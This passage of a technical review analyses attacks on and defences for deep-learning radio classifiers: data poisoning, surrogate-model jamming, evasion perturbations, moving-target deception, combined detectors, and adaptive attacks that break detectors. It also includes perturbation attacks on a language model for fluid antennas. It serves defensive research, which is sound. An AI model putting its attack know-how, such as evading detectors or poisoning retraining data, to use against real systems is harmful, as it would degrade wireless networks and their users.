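| Meta-learning | 53.6 | 46.5 | 39.1 | 5 | 0.46 s |

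Random guessing among seven modulations would be wrong 85.7% of the time, so the unprepared model started no better than chance. Meta-learning reduced both the errors and the number of examples needed, but required more training beforehand (610 seconds, against 420 for adversarial training). Much of its advantage was present before the model adapted, so the method is partly proactive.

An adaptation time of 0.46 seconds is impressive, although an xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds would make 46 decisions in that time. The classifier still misread 39% of signals after ten examples of each modulation, which is less impressive. The researchers measured errors only on the new dataset, so the results do not show how much the model forgot about the old one. They also tested only one change of channel and attack, whereas a deployed classifier would face many in succession. Both datasets came from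 public recordings and simulations rather than a live radio under attack.

The method also assumes that the labelled signals carry the same attack as the rest. An attacker who knows when the pilots arrive could perturb only the data. The classifier would then learn about the new channel from its labelled signals but very little about the attack.

### Learning from data that the attacker controls

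The most serious objection to learning from attacks is that the attacker can corrupt some of the training data, as the jammer did by making a base station's correct decisions look like mistakes. Retraining gives the attacker a chance to poison a model it could not reach before deployment.

Barth and colleagues' learner is less exposed to this. An attacker can stage attacks on route A to draw the budget away from route B, but it must spend resources on them, and the theorem covers every sequence of attacks, including decoys. The learner also uses only the route each attack followed, and the model assumes this information is correct. A neural network learns from the content of the signals, which the attacker can choose, so the theorem does not bound the damage in that case.

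A false training example can do more harm when the classifier learns from few examples. If a classifier adapts to five labelled signals per modulation, one false example is 20% of its labelled data for that modulation, compared with 0.5% if it had 200. Using pilot signals makes false labels harder to insert, because the receiver already knows which modulation to expect. However, the attacker can still perturb the pilots, and using pilots does not protect the unlabelled signals.

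Q-Protect, a reward alarm for a base station that learns how to allocate spectrum, takes the opposite approach and stops the station's learning when rewards fall. Stopping is right if the attacker is trying to corrupt the model, but it leaves the model exposed if the attacker is exploiting a weakness that retraining could fix. The fall in rewards may look the same in both cases.

A defender can reduce the risk by keeping a set of trusted signals from before deployment and rejecting any update that lowers the model's accuracy on them. This would catch crude poisoning, such as the base station's false mistakes, if it made the model noticeably worse. It would miss a Trojan, which does not change how the model handles ordinary signals. It may also reject a useful update when the channel has changed so much that the trusted signals no longer resemble those the receiver gets.

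## The case for making the system unpredictable

A defender that retrains on recent signals risks learning from data that the attacker controls. The attacker faces the same problem, because many wireless attacks begin with a surrogate model trained on the victim's behaviour. The defender can make the surrogate inaccurate by behaving misleadingly, or by changing its behaviour before the attacker has finished learning.

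A transmitter that behaves consistently reveals a lot to an attacker. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, describe an attacker that recognises acknowledgements without decoding them, because they are short and follow a longer transmission. The gaps between acknowledgements are whole multiples of the transmitter's time slot, so the attacker can work out when each slot begins and when the transmitter senses the channel. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that a defence that never changes gives attackers time for this kind of study.

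### Deliberate wrong transmissions

In the simulation by Sagduyu and colleagues, a transmitter shares one channel with background traffic. It measures the channel's power at the start of each slot, and a neural network uses the ten latest measurements to decide whether the channel is idle. Without an attack, the transmitter sent data successfully in 95 of 96 idle slots, a normalised throughput of 98.96%.

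As in the 5G radar scenario, the attacker trained a surrogate model on 500 slots to predict acknowledgements, then transmitted during the sensing period whenever the model predicted one. In a test, the surrogate missed 4 of 95 successful transmissions. The attack cut throughput to 3.13%, or 3 of 96 idle slots.

The transmitter defends itself by sometimes acting against its classifier, transmitting when the classifier predicts a busy channel or staying silent when it predicts an idle one. These wrong actions poison the attacker's surrogate model by putting misleading labels into its training data. Adding random changes to the transmitter's network would do little to stop the attack, because the attacker sees only whether an acknowledgement follows. Small changes rarely affect that, and large ones would spoil the transmitter's own decisions.

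The transmitter uses the classifier's confidence to choose which decisions to reverse. The classifier gives each slot a score between 0 and 1, and calls the slot idle if the score is below a boundary $\tau$. The transmitter considers reversing a decision only if the score is below a lower threshold $\tau_0$ or above an upper threshold $\tau_1$, where, according to *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (2020), its behaviour is most predictable. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a wrong action at a score of 0.03 contradicts a clear pattern, while one at 0.45 does little to confuse the attacker, who probably finds such slots hard to predict anyway. However, confident decisions are usually right, so nearly every reversal wastes an idle slot or collides with other traffic.

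To set a defence level of 20%, the transmitter chooses $\tau_0$ so that 20% of the slots it classifies as idle score below $\tau_0$, and $\tau_1$ so that 20% of the slots it classifies as busy score above $\tau_1$. It then reverses its decisions in those slots with some probability, since a fixed rule would be easier to learn. It can try several levels and keep the one with the highest throughput.

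| Defence level | Successes the surrogate missed | Other slots it mistook for successes | Throughput under attack | Share of transmissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 75% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| 20% | 35% | 9% | 42% | 29% |
| 40% | 43% | 10% | 51% | 18% |
| 60% | 69% | 17% | 76% | 18% |
| 80% | 93% | 11% | 56% | 13% |

(The paper's own table has the headings of the two error columns the other way round, which contradicts the figures in its text.)

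The defence damages the surrogate, which missed more than two thirds of the successes at the 60% level. Throughput peaked at 76.04%. It fell at the 80% level because the transmitter's own decisions became too unreliable.

However, the misled surrogate may not explain the recovery in throughput. At the 60% level, a throughput of 76.04% means 73 successes, and if these were 18.07% of all transmissions, the transmitter transmitted in 404 of the 500 slots. This attacker jams only the sensing period, so a transmitter that ignored its sensor and transmitted in 404 random slots would have used about 81% of the idle slots. The defence clearly beat random transmission at the same rate only at the 20% level, with 40 successes against about 27. At the 60% level, 331 transmissions failed, and most of them must have collided with the background traffic that sensing is meant to protect.

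Sagduyu and colleagues suggest reducing this harm by having the receiver deceive the attacker. In an idle slot chosen for deception, the transmitter sends its data with a one-bit flag that tells the receiver not to acknowledge the data. In a busy slot, it sends only the flag, and the receiver acknowledges data that the transmitter never sent. The attacker collects the same false labels, but the idle slots still carry data. However, the transmitter no longer gets its usual confirmation that those data arrived.

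Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, treat the choice of level as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. If $p_d$ is the defence level, $H$ the attacker's choice of network settings and $V$ the throughput, the transmitter solves

$$\max_{p_d}\;\min_{H}\;V(p_d,H).$$

The attacker in this study imitates a high-priority user, and the transmitter backs off for two slots whenever it classifies a signal as coming from one. The attack reduced throughput from 79.62% to 11.92%. In response, the transmitter deliberately reversed a percentage of the more confident half of its decisions. It tried 11 percentages, first in steps of five points and then in steps of one around the best result, while the attacker retrained against each. Reversing 22% of that half, or about 11% of all decisions, worked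 best and gave a throughput of 32.31%.

That result probably exaggerates the gain. Levels of 21% and 23% gave throughput of only about 26%, which was also the average over all 11 levels. The reported percentages imply 260 idle slots, so chance would typically move each result by nearly three points, and choosing the highest of the 11 favours a lucky one. Still, the average was more than twice the throughput without a defence.

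Far fewer errors were enough in a 5G example from Sagduyu and colleagues. The attacker observes which phones the base station accepts and trains a network to imitate their signals. When the base station refused 1% of requests, chosen from the phones it recognised most confidently, the attacker's success rate fell from 90.0% to 68.2%. Refusing 2% cut it to 61.8%, but refusing more brought almost no further benefit. A refused phone can try again, but so can the attacker, which still succeeds about 60% of the time.

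### Disguising the modulation

In *Deep Learning Models as Moving Targets to Counter Modulation Classification Attacks* (INFOCOM 2024), Hoque and Rahbari use evasion, usually a form of attack, as a defence. Their adversary is an eavesdropper who classifies a signal's modulation in order to analyse the traffic or jam selected transmissions. The transmitter perturbs its own signal so that the eavesdropper's classifier gives the wrong answer.

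The perturbation makes one modulation look like a more complex one. A BPSK symbol, for example, is a point at (1, 0) or (−1, 0) on the I/Q plane. To disguise BPSK as QPSK, the transmitter uses a neural network's decision boundaries and a method such as projected gradient descent to move the point into the region that the network labels QPSK, but not so far that it looks like 16-QAM. All the symbols in a frame get the same disguise.

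The intended receiver corrects for the channel, subtracts the perturbation and decodes the signal as usual. In simulations at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 20 dB, its bit error rate was nearly the same as without the perturbation. This assumes that the receiver knows the perturbation exactly. Perturbations of this kind normally depend on the signal, so the receiver would need to reproduce them before it has decoded the data.

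A fixed mask fails over time because the eavesdropper can keep collecting masked signals and improving its classifier. Hoque and Rahbari simulated this in four stages. The eavesdropper began with a recurrent network, which failed completely. A convolutional network with one layer did somewhat better, and adding a second layer improved it further. Finally, the eavesdropper added masked signals to its training data and identified every modulation correctly.

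The moving target defence keeps changing the neural network and the algorithm that together generate the mask. In the experiment, five networks and five algorithms gave 25 pairs. A selector tests random samples of pairs and picks one that performs well, while a scheduler uses a random walk to decide when to change it. The transmitter and receiver secretly share the pool of pairs in advance and replace it after a while. The transmitter identifies the current pair with an unencrypted number in each frame, and five bits are enough for 25 pairs.

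Against this defence, the eavesdropper identified about 38% of modulations at its first attempt and at most about 40% after it added layers and trained on perturbed signals. Random guessing among the four modulations would be right 25% of the time, so the eavesdropper still gained some information. The simulations included noise but no fading, and Hoque and Rahbari leave over-the-air tests to future work.

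### Alternating between policies

The user with 16 channels in the work of Wang and colleagues switches to another policy when a jammer has learned the first. This helps only if what the jammer learned about one policy is useless against the other. Wang and colleagues count how often each policy succeeds on channel $a$ and then on channel $b$, $\tau$ slots later. If these counts are $M^1_\tau(a,b)$ and $M^2_\tau(a,b)$, the overlap between the policies is

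$$R_\tau=\frac{\sum_{a,b}M^1_\tau(a,b)\,M^2_\tau(a,b)}{\sum_{a,b}M^1_\tau(a,b)\;\sum_{a,b}M^2_\tau(a,b)} .$$

Training alternates between the two policies, each time steering one away from the moves the other makes most often, until the overlap is negligible. One policy ended up moving mostly between neighbouring channels, while the other usually skipped them.

The training encourages both policies to use the same channels in a different order. Giving each policy its own set of channels would be an easy way to get zero overlap, but the user's current channel would then reveal which policy it was using, and the jammer could learn a single combined pattern that works against both.

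Without a jammer, the alternative policies found a good channel 80.5% and 71.5% of the time, compared with about 95% for the original policy when it made no random choices. They are therefore worth using only under attack, when they raise accuracy from 14% to about 52%.

Two other defences in the same study choose channels at random. The simpler one ranks the channels by how promising they look and picks among them with probabilities that it adjusts according to recent accuracy. It reached 39%, or about 30% if the user cannot tell whether a jammed channel would otherwise have been good.

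The other defence reached about 90%. The user trains its own imitation of the jammer, in effect a surrogate model, to predict the user's choices as the real jammer does. If the imitation predicts that the user's first choice is safe, the user takes it. If not, the user picks at random, usually avoiding its first choice. The imitation chose the same channel as the real jammer 82% of the time on average, so the user rarely gave up a good channel unnecessarily. The defence assumes that the jammer also learns from rewards, although the imitation worked with different network sizes and reward schemes.

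### Always random, or random when losses suggest an attack

These methods can be proactive or reactive, depending on what triggers them. Changing the masks is proactive because the scheduler does it whether or not there has been an alarm, whereas policy alternation is reactive because the user switches only when its accuracy has dropped.

Deliberate wrong transmissions can be a proactive or a reactive defence. A transmitter could make them at a constant rate, which is proactive, but searching for the best rate is reactive because the search responds to losses. Without an attacker, every wrong action lowers throughput, so the search ends at 0%, and the transmitter does not have to know whether an attacker is present. Sagduyu and colleagues call their 5G version proactive, but they also suggest monitoring performance to adjust the number of wrong decisions.

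A defence that waits for losses avoids unnecessary errors, but an attacker who is only listening causes no losses, so the defence level stays at zero while the attacker trains an accurate surrogate. The first attack then succeeds, and false labels help afterwards only if the attacker retrains. A constant low level of defence would affect the first surrogate, but at the 10% level the surrogate still identified 89% of successes.

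The simpler random defence of Wang and colleagues addresses this by making the user more random when accuracy is high than when it is low. Their jammer alternates between attacking and listening, and the user's accuracy recovers while the jammer listens. High accuracy may therefore mean that the jammer is learning, which is the best time to mislead it.

### An attacker who has the model or keeps relearning

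False labels don't stop an attacker who already has an accurate model, because the attacker no longer needs to learn from the victim's behaviour. Random actions may still make individual predictions wrong, but each one reduces the defender's throughput. Changing the mask wouldn't stop an eavesdropper who had obtained the secret pool, because they could read the number in each frame and remove the mask just as the receiver does.

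Rotating models is also weak protection for a receiver that faces evasion attacks. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, note that interference crafted for one modulation classifier can fool others as well. An attacker may therefore not need to know which one is in use. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing* similarly criticises an image defence that picks at random from three to six models known to the attacker, because one altered image might fool all of them. It proposes instead that each device generate its own ensemble of models locally, so that attackers don't have copies.

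An attacker who keeps relearning is a fairer test of unpredictability, which is meant to defeat learning. Policy alternation does reasonably well against one. The jammer retrained for 200 slots before each new attack, and the user checked its own accuracy only every 2,000 slots, but that accuracy still stayed around 52%. The jammer in the experiment returned to its initial policy each time it retrained, however, and with only two policies in use, a jammer that remembered both could recognise the current one and load the right response.

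The evidence for changing masks is weaker. In the run that Hoque and Rahbari describe in detail, the eavesdropper was always improving its classifier for a pair that the transmitter had already replaced. A more patient eavesdropper could store its recordings, sort them by the unencrypted number, and train a classifier for each pair. Hoque and Rahbari estimate the adversary's work by multiplying the work of breaking one fixed mask by the number of networks and the number of algorithms. They call this cubic, but for their pool it means 25 times the work. The defence therefore depends on replacing the pool before the eavesdropper has recorded enough of each pair to train on.

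Deliberate errors have a similar limit. If a transmitter randomly reverses 22% of its decisions in a certain kind of slot, 78% of the labels there are still right. An attacker with 500 examples may be confused, but one with many thousands can average out the errors and recover the usual behaviour. Reversing more than half of the decisions would prevent this, but then the transmitter would be wrong more often than right.

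An attacker could also stop using the acknowledgements. In the shared-channel example, it uses them only to predict when the channel will be idle, and it could learn that by watching the background traffic directly. False acknowledgements would not affect a surrogate trained this way.

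## The case for combining the two

Each defence so far lets some attacks through, and the argument for combining them is that each can make up for the other's failures. Hardening limits the damage from attacks that go undetected, and detection catches some of the signals that a hardened model still gets wrong. In *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) urged designers to use reactive and proactive security as complements.

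The benefit depends on where the errors fall. An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the signal and the detector also misses it:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(\text{mislabelled})\times\Pr(\text{missed}\mid\text{mislabelled}).$$

Suppose an attacker sends 100 perturbed signals, of which a hardened classifier mislabels 40 and a detector misses 30. If the detector is equally likely to miss a mislabelled signal and a correctly labelled one, 12 attacks succeed. If all 30 misses are among the 40 mislabelled signals, 30 attacks succeed, and hardening has stopped none of the attacks that the detector missed. If all 30 are among the 60 correctly labelled signals, no attacks succeed. So if a paper reports only the accuracy and the detection rate, the number of successful attacks could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

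### Rejection on top of a hardened network

*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, first published in 2022, adds neural rejection to an adversarially trained network. Ordinary adversarial training attacks every training signal with the same strength. This can distort the boundaries between classes, because the network loses accuracy on some clean signals in order to fit strongly perturbed ones. The hybrid gives each signal its own attack strength $\varepsilon_i$. If a projected gradient descent attack fails to fool the network, $\varepsilon_i$ increases for the next round of training. If the attack succeeds, $\varepsilon_i$ stays the same, so signals near a boundary face only weak attacks.

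The labels also become less certain as the attacks get stronger:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u .$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label, $c$ is a constant and $u$ comes from a uniform distribution. If $c\,\varepsilon_i=0.2$, the correct label gets 80% of the weight and $u$ the other 20%.

After training, neural rejection uses a support vector machine to label or reject each signal. The researchers expected adversarial training to help this detector by pushing the features of different modulations further apart, leaving more space between them where it can reject a signal. Their plots of the last layer show wider gaps than in a network trained on noisy signals and softened labels. However, Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues had found that autoencoder pre-training made attacks harder for a different detector to spot from the classifier's outputs.

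The researchers tested VT-CNN2 on 1,000 signals from RML2016.10a at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. They computed the attacks through both the network and the support vector machine, and set every system that had a detector to reject 10% of clean signals. As in the earlier tests of neural rejection, a rejected attack counts as a success for the defence.

At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −20 dB, the adversarially trained network was 17 percentage points more accurate than the noise-trained one without rejection, and about 12 points more accurate when both used rejection. Rejection therefore added about five points less to the adversarially trained network's accuracy. That network made fewer errors for the detector to catch, so the smaller gain does not show that the two defences fail on the same signals. For example, a detector that caught 30% of either network's errors would also reduce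 the gap from 17 points to 12. The reason for combining the defences this way was that adversarial training would improve the detector, but the smaller gain is no evidence that it did.

The hybrid was also 30 points more accurate than an earlier defence that combined adversarial retraining with an anomaly-detecting autoencoder. The autoencoder's accuracy was only 10% when the attack took account of it, so adding a detector to a hardened model can achieve very little. *Mitigating Adversarial Interference in Deep Learning-based Wireless Signal Classification Receivers* describes a similar pairing, in which retraining corrects errors and a detector flags signals that lie far from the training data.

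On clean signals, the undefended network was 74.5% accurate, the hardened network 75.5%, and the full hybrid 78.7%. The hybrid's higher accuracy is surprising because it rejects a tenth of clean signals. Either the support vector machine classifies much better than the network's own output layer, or the figure excludes the rejected signals.

### One network with two outputs

*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* puts both parts in a single network. The network cuts a signal into short patches and turns each into a vector of 128 numbers. It then adds two more vectors, called tokens, whose starting values are learned in training. All the vectors pass through four layers, where each draws information from the others. The network then uses one token to identify the modulation and the other, the indicator token, to detect whether the signal has been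 attacked.

The training loss is

$$\text{loss}=\beta\,\text{loss}_1+(1-\beta)\,\text{loss}_2,\qquad \beta=0.1 ,$$

where $\text{loss}_1$ is the classification loss and $\text{loss}_2$ the detection loss. Detection therefore gets nine times the weight of classification. The researchers started from a network trained on clean signals to preserve its clean accuracy.

The test of the new network used 1,000 clean signals from RML2016.10a and 1,000 attacked ones, all at 10 dB, with attacks aimed at both outputs. The baselines were an ordinary transformer, an adversarially trained transformer, neural rejection, and a smaller transformer that learned from a robust larger one. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the new network was than two of these baselines.

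| Attack | Lead over adversarially trained transformer | Lead over neural rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, −20 dB | 10 | 26 |
| Fast gradient method, −20 dB | 13 | 30 |
| Basic iterative method (repeated sign steps), limit 0.0012 per value | 23 | 35 |

These figures are averages over a set of signals that is half clean and half attacked. If two systems do equally well on clean signals, a lead of 10 points overall means a lead of 20 points on attacked ones. On a second dataset, with fading and bursts of impulsive noise, the lead over the adversarially trained transformer was about 25 points at −20 dB. Including clean signals in the score is fairer than testing only attacked ones, because a detector that flagged everything would get half the signals wrong. But the paper does not report a separate false alarm rate.

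The results at −10 dB suggest that the indicator token and the classifier fail together under projected gradient descent but not under the fast gradient method. The paper gives miss rates even for systems with no detector, so a miss must mean an attacked signal that the system neither flags nor labels correctly. Under projected gradient descent, the token flagged 68% of attacked signals and the miss rate was 32%, which implies that the classifier mislabelled practically every attack the token did not flag. Under the fast gradient method, the token flagged 89% and the miss rate was almost zero, so the classifier must have labelled nearly all of the remaining 11% correctly.

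The difference probably comes from how the attacks search. The fast gradient method takes one step and does not check the result, while projected gradient descent keeps adjusting the perturbation until both outputs are wrong. Testing the two parts separately would therefore overestimate how well each compensates for the other's errors under this kind of attack.

The two outputs are also closely linked inside the network. Under attack, the adversarially trained transformer gave high attention to an average of 165 of a signal's 256 I and Q values, while the network with the indicator token gave it to only 38. Learning to detect attacks seems to have changed which values the classifier attends to. This may be why it performs better, but it also means one perturbation to those values can make both outputs wrong.

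### Sending flagged signals to another classifier

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector to choose between two classifiers. Signals that look clean go to the original classifier. The defence removes some samples from each flagged signal, then passes the signal to a second classifier fine-tuned on attacked signals with the same samples removed.

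To choose which samples to remove, they use Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input values, and the winnings are the probability that the classifier gives to the correct modulation. If $F$ is the set of all inputs and $f(S)$ is the output when the classifier sees only the subset $S$, the value of input $i$ is

$$\Phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

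This is the average change that input $i$ makes across all orders of adding the inputs. Suppose the probability of the correct modulation is 0.1 with no inputs, 0.5 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 0.3 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. B adds nothing if it comes first and lowers the probability by 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is −0.1. Removing B would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.5.

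A signal with 128 I/Q pairs has far too many subsets to try, so Dong and colleagues estimate the values from the classifier's gradients. They add up the values at each of the 128 positions over 330 attacked signals whose modulations they know, then remove the positions with the most negative totals from every flagged signal. They keep positions with less negative totals because a position that harms recognition of one modulation may help with another.

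The known signals need to have undergone the same attack as the rest. Using 165 or 40 of them instead of 330 made almost no difference under weaker attacks. Under the strongest attack, which could change each I or Q value by up to 0.1, accuracy fell by about 5% with 165 signals and 9% with 40.

The tests used signals from RML2016.10a with signal-to-noise ratios above 7 dB. The detector passed about 97% of clean signals. It caught nearly all projected gradient descent attacks at medium and high strengths, but fewer Carlini-Wagner attacks. At the highest attack strength, the full defence was more accurate than the undefended classifier by about 25 percentage points under the fast gradient sign method, 34 under projected gradient descent and 51 under the basic iterative method. Under Carlini-Wagner, it beat both adversarial training and randomised smoothing by more than 20 points. Against weak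 projected gradient descent, however, a classifier trained on that attack was competitive.

Dong and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned classifier without removing any samples. Removal clearly raised average accuracy over the four attacks, and the advantage grew with attack strength. But they did not compare their method with removing positions at random. Removing any position shortens the signal and moves later samples forward, which might disrupt a perturbation regardless of which positions the defender chose.

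This design gives up one of the main benefits of combining defences. An attack that the detector misses reaches the original, unhardened classifier, so hardening does not limit the damage. This matters most for Carlini-Wagner attacks, which the detector catches least often.

In return, the switch improves accuracy on clean signals. Suppose the original classifier is right on 85% of clean signals and 30% of attacked ones, the fine-tuned classifier is right on 75% and 80%, and the detector misses 20% of attacks. With the switch, accuracy is about 85% on clean signals and 70% on attacked ones. This is more accurate overall than sending everything to the fine-tuned classifier, as long as the attacker perturbs fewer than about half of the signals. Dong and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned classifier on all signals, so the detector's contribution remains unknown.

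### A defence that keeps evolving

The three designs above stay fixed after deployment, or change only when someone retrains them. In *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (November 2025), Son, Chien and Kim proposed adaptive evolutionary defence, which keeps changing along with the attacks. They consider it impossible to stop every attack, so they aim to keep performance above a minimum acceptable level, $T_{\min}$.

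The defence has three components. A policy generator proposes defences with the help of a language model trained on telecommunications data, which rules out proposals the network could not carry out. The generator also regularly alters and recombines successful defences so that the system does not settle on one that works against only one attack. A fitness evaluator tests the proposals against simulated attacks, such as gradient-based perturbations, selective jamming and data poisoning. A coordinator introduces the best defences in stages and returns to an earlier one if performance falls towards the minimum.

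When the system has not detected an attack, it runs the following loop:

1. The policy generator produces a set of defences and a set of attacks.
2. The fitness evaluator uses small, fast models to estimate how each would affect accuracy. It tests only the most promising candidates in a digital twin, a simulation that the operator keeps up to date with the real network.
3. While accuracy is below $T_{\min}$, the generator adjusts the defences and the evaluator tests them again.
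4. The coordinator deploys the result, feeds the observed network conditions back to the generator, and saves the settings once accuracy reaches $T_{\min}$.
5. The evaluator strengthens the simulated attacks against the defences that passed, and the loop starts again.

When the system detects an attack, it switches from proactive to reactive defence. The coordinator freezes non-essential updates and restricts access. The evaluator identifies the type and extent of the attack, and the generator retrieves emergency defences and adjusts them until accuracy recovers. The evaluator then records the attack for later retraining. If the attack is entirely new, the coordinator falls back on proven defences while the system learns about it.

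The system uses the digital twin to judge whether a defence works, but a defence that scores above $T_{\min}$ in the simulation may score lower in the real network. Son and colleagues also warn that attackers could manipulate digital twins, but the loop has no independent check on the twin's accuracy.

The case study uses Port-LLM, a language model for fluid antennas. A fluid antenna can move its active element among several positions, called ports, and Port-LLM predicts the best one. The attacker perturbs the channel measurements the model receives and uses the model's loss to improve the perturbations. The researchers measured accuracy after each pass through the training data.

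At first the attacked and unattacked models fluctuated similarly, because both were still learning and the attack was not yet effective. After training settled, the unattacked model stayed at about 95% accuracy, while the attacked model's accuracy declined, clearly so from the second period of attack onwards. The model with the evolutionary defence took longer to train but then remained stable.

Son and colleagues conclude that proactive defences work only when threats are stable and predictable. Their experiment does not support this claim, because it did not include a proactive defence. The only accuracy they state is 95%, for the unattacked model. They report that the attacked model declined and the defended one stayed stable, but they give no final values for either and no value for $T_{\min}$. They cite two earlier works on the weaknesses of proactive defence, one on zero-trust security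 for vehicle networks and one on moving target defence. Moving target defence is a strange example of an inflexible defence, since it works by changing.

A better comparison would be with Port-LLM given ordinary adversarial training on the same evolving attacks. The evolutionary defence also ran during training, so its success may come largely from exposure to attacks, which is a proactive measure. If adversarial training did equally well, the generator, evaluator and coordinator would have added nothing in this test.

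*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* notes that most adversarial training generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks, which better supports a weaker version of the claim. But the word "only" is too strong, because the guarantee of randomised smoothing does not depend on the attacker's method.

### Combination or extra computation

A combined system often uses more computation than the defences it is compared with, and a defender could put the same resources into a larger hardened model or a voting ensemble. To show that the combination itself helps, an experiment should test the same model with no defence, hardening alone, detection alone and both, using equal computation for each.

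| Design | Hardening alone | Detection alone | Rival with similar running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rejection with noisy training and softened labels | Not tested | Tested | Plain neural rejection |
| Hybrid of adversarial training and rejection | Tested | Only on a noise-trained network | Noise-trained network with rejection |
| Indicator token | Tested | Not tested | Adversarially trained transformer |
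| SHAP-based defence | Tested, but with different training | Not tested | None |
| Adaptive evolutionary defence | Not tested | Not tested | None |

None of these experiments tests all four versions, but two papers together come close. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* found that neural rejection alone beat the undefended network, and that adding noisy training and softened labels improved it further. A later paper from the hybrid's researchers tested a network with noisy training and softened labels but no rejection. The earlier paper used fast gradient method attacks and the later one used projected gradient descent, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

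The indicator token is the best evidence that combining defences helps for reasons other than extra computation. The network with the token took 0.21 seconds to process 1,000 signals, the same as the adversarially trained transformer it outperformed. Neural rejection took 2.43 seconds, more than 11 times as long, and was less accurate than both. Computing time during operation therefore cannot explain the token's advantage, although the paper does not compare the computation needed for training.

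The adversarially trained transformer was still at a disadvantage because it could not reject signals. The researchers could have let it reject any signal for which its highest class probability fell below a threshold, chosen to give the same false alarm rate as the token. This would need almost no extra computation and would show whether the token detects attacks better than the classifier's own uncertainty does.

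The SHAP-based defence is harder to judge. It runs a detector network as well as a classifier, and it uses 330 labelled examples of the current attack, which ordinary adversarial training does not have. Its advantage could come from the combination, the detector or the labelled examples.

Building the detector and the classifier differently might make their errors coincide less often. Sahay and Brinton found that attacks designed for one modulation classifier do not transfer directly to classifiers with other architectures, so a detector with its own architecture might catch attacks aimed only at the classifier. The hybrid and the indicator token do little to exploit this, because the hybrid's detector uses the classifier's features and the token shares the classifier's whole network. The SHAP-based defence has a separate detector, but its layers are similar to the classifier's. None of the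 papers reports how many attacked signals each part missed and how many both missed, although this would only require comparing the two outputs for each signal.

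## Whether defences survive an attacker who knows them

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Testing a defence only against attacks made without that knowledge can make it look stronger than it is.

Suppose 1,000 perturbations within the power limit would make a classifier misread a signal, and a detector recognises 980 of them. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector picks one roughly at random and is caught about 98% of the time. An attacker who knows the detector looks for one of the other 20, and if the search succeeds, the detection rate is zero. Testing against the first attacker measures how common detectable perturbations are, but security depends on whether undetectable ones exist and how hard they are to find.

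Tests can also overstate a denoiser's robustness if they use perturbations designed for the classifier alone, because these were not designed to survive denoising. Certificates from randomised smoothing avoid this problem because the proof covers every perturbation within the certified radius.

### Ten detectors in 2017 and thirteen defences in 2020

The standard demonstration comes from image classification. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They considered three attackers. The first does not know there is a detector. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows the kind of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters, so it trains a copy on separate data.

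Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed even against the first attacker, who used a strong attack. Against the second attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Keeping the detectors' parameters secret did not protect them either, because attacks designed on a copy also worked.

One of the ten defences was a network trained to put attacked images in a separate class. On the digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it, and labelled half of the rest correctly. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at this network, they succeeded every time, though the average change they needed rose about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. For a radio attacker, that would mean 0.8 dB more power. On the photographs, a detector of this kind did poorly even against an attacker who didn't know about it, with a false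 alarm rate of 40% when it caught 70% of attacks.

They also found that the result depends heavily on what the attacker tries to optimise. The most obvious objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was, so an adaptive attack may fail only because the researchers chose a poor objective. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), their advice to designers included reporting both detection and false alarm rates and testing on more than handwritten digits. The same review notes that a stronger attack in 2018 broke feature squeezing, a detector that compares an image with a coarsened copy.

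The share of new defences tested against adaptive attackers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported every result. All thirteen were substantially less accurate under attack than their designers had claimed, and most did no better than an undefended model. All but one of the design teams replied, and those that did agreed that the attacks worked.

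The re-tests used only well-known tools, and the attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, so they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test. They also concluded that a designer who claims a benefit needs a strong adaptive test to support it, but they did not conclude that the underlying ideas were worthless.

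They found that, although many papers claimed to strengthen adversarial training by adding a new component, several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained them on an attack too weak to find the model's real mistakes.

Adversarial training itself has held up better. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) calls the method's performance poor but counts it among the few defences that keep any advantage under adaptive testing. It adds that the 2020 guidelines have greatly reduced the number of weak defences that attract attention.

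### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

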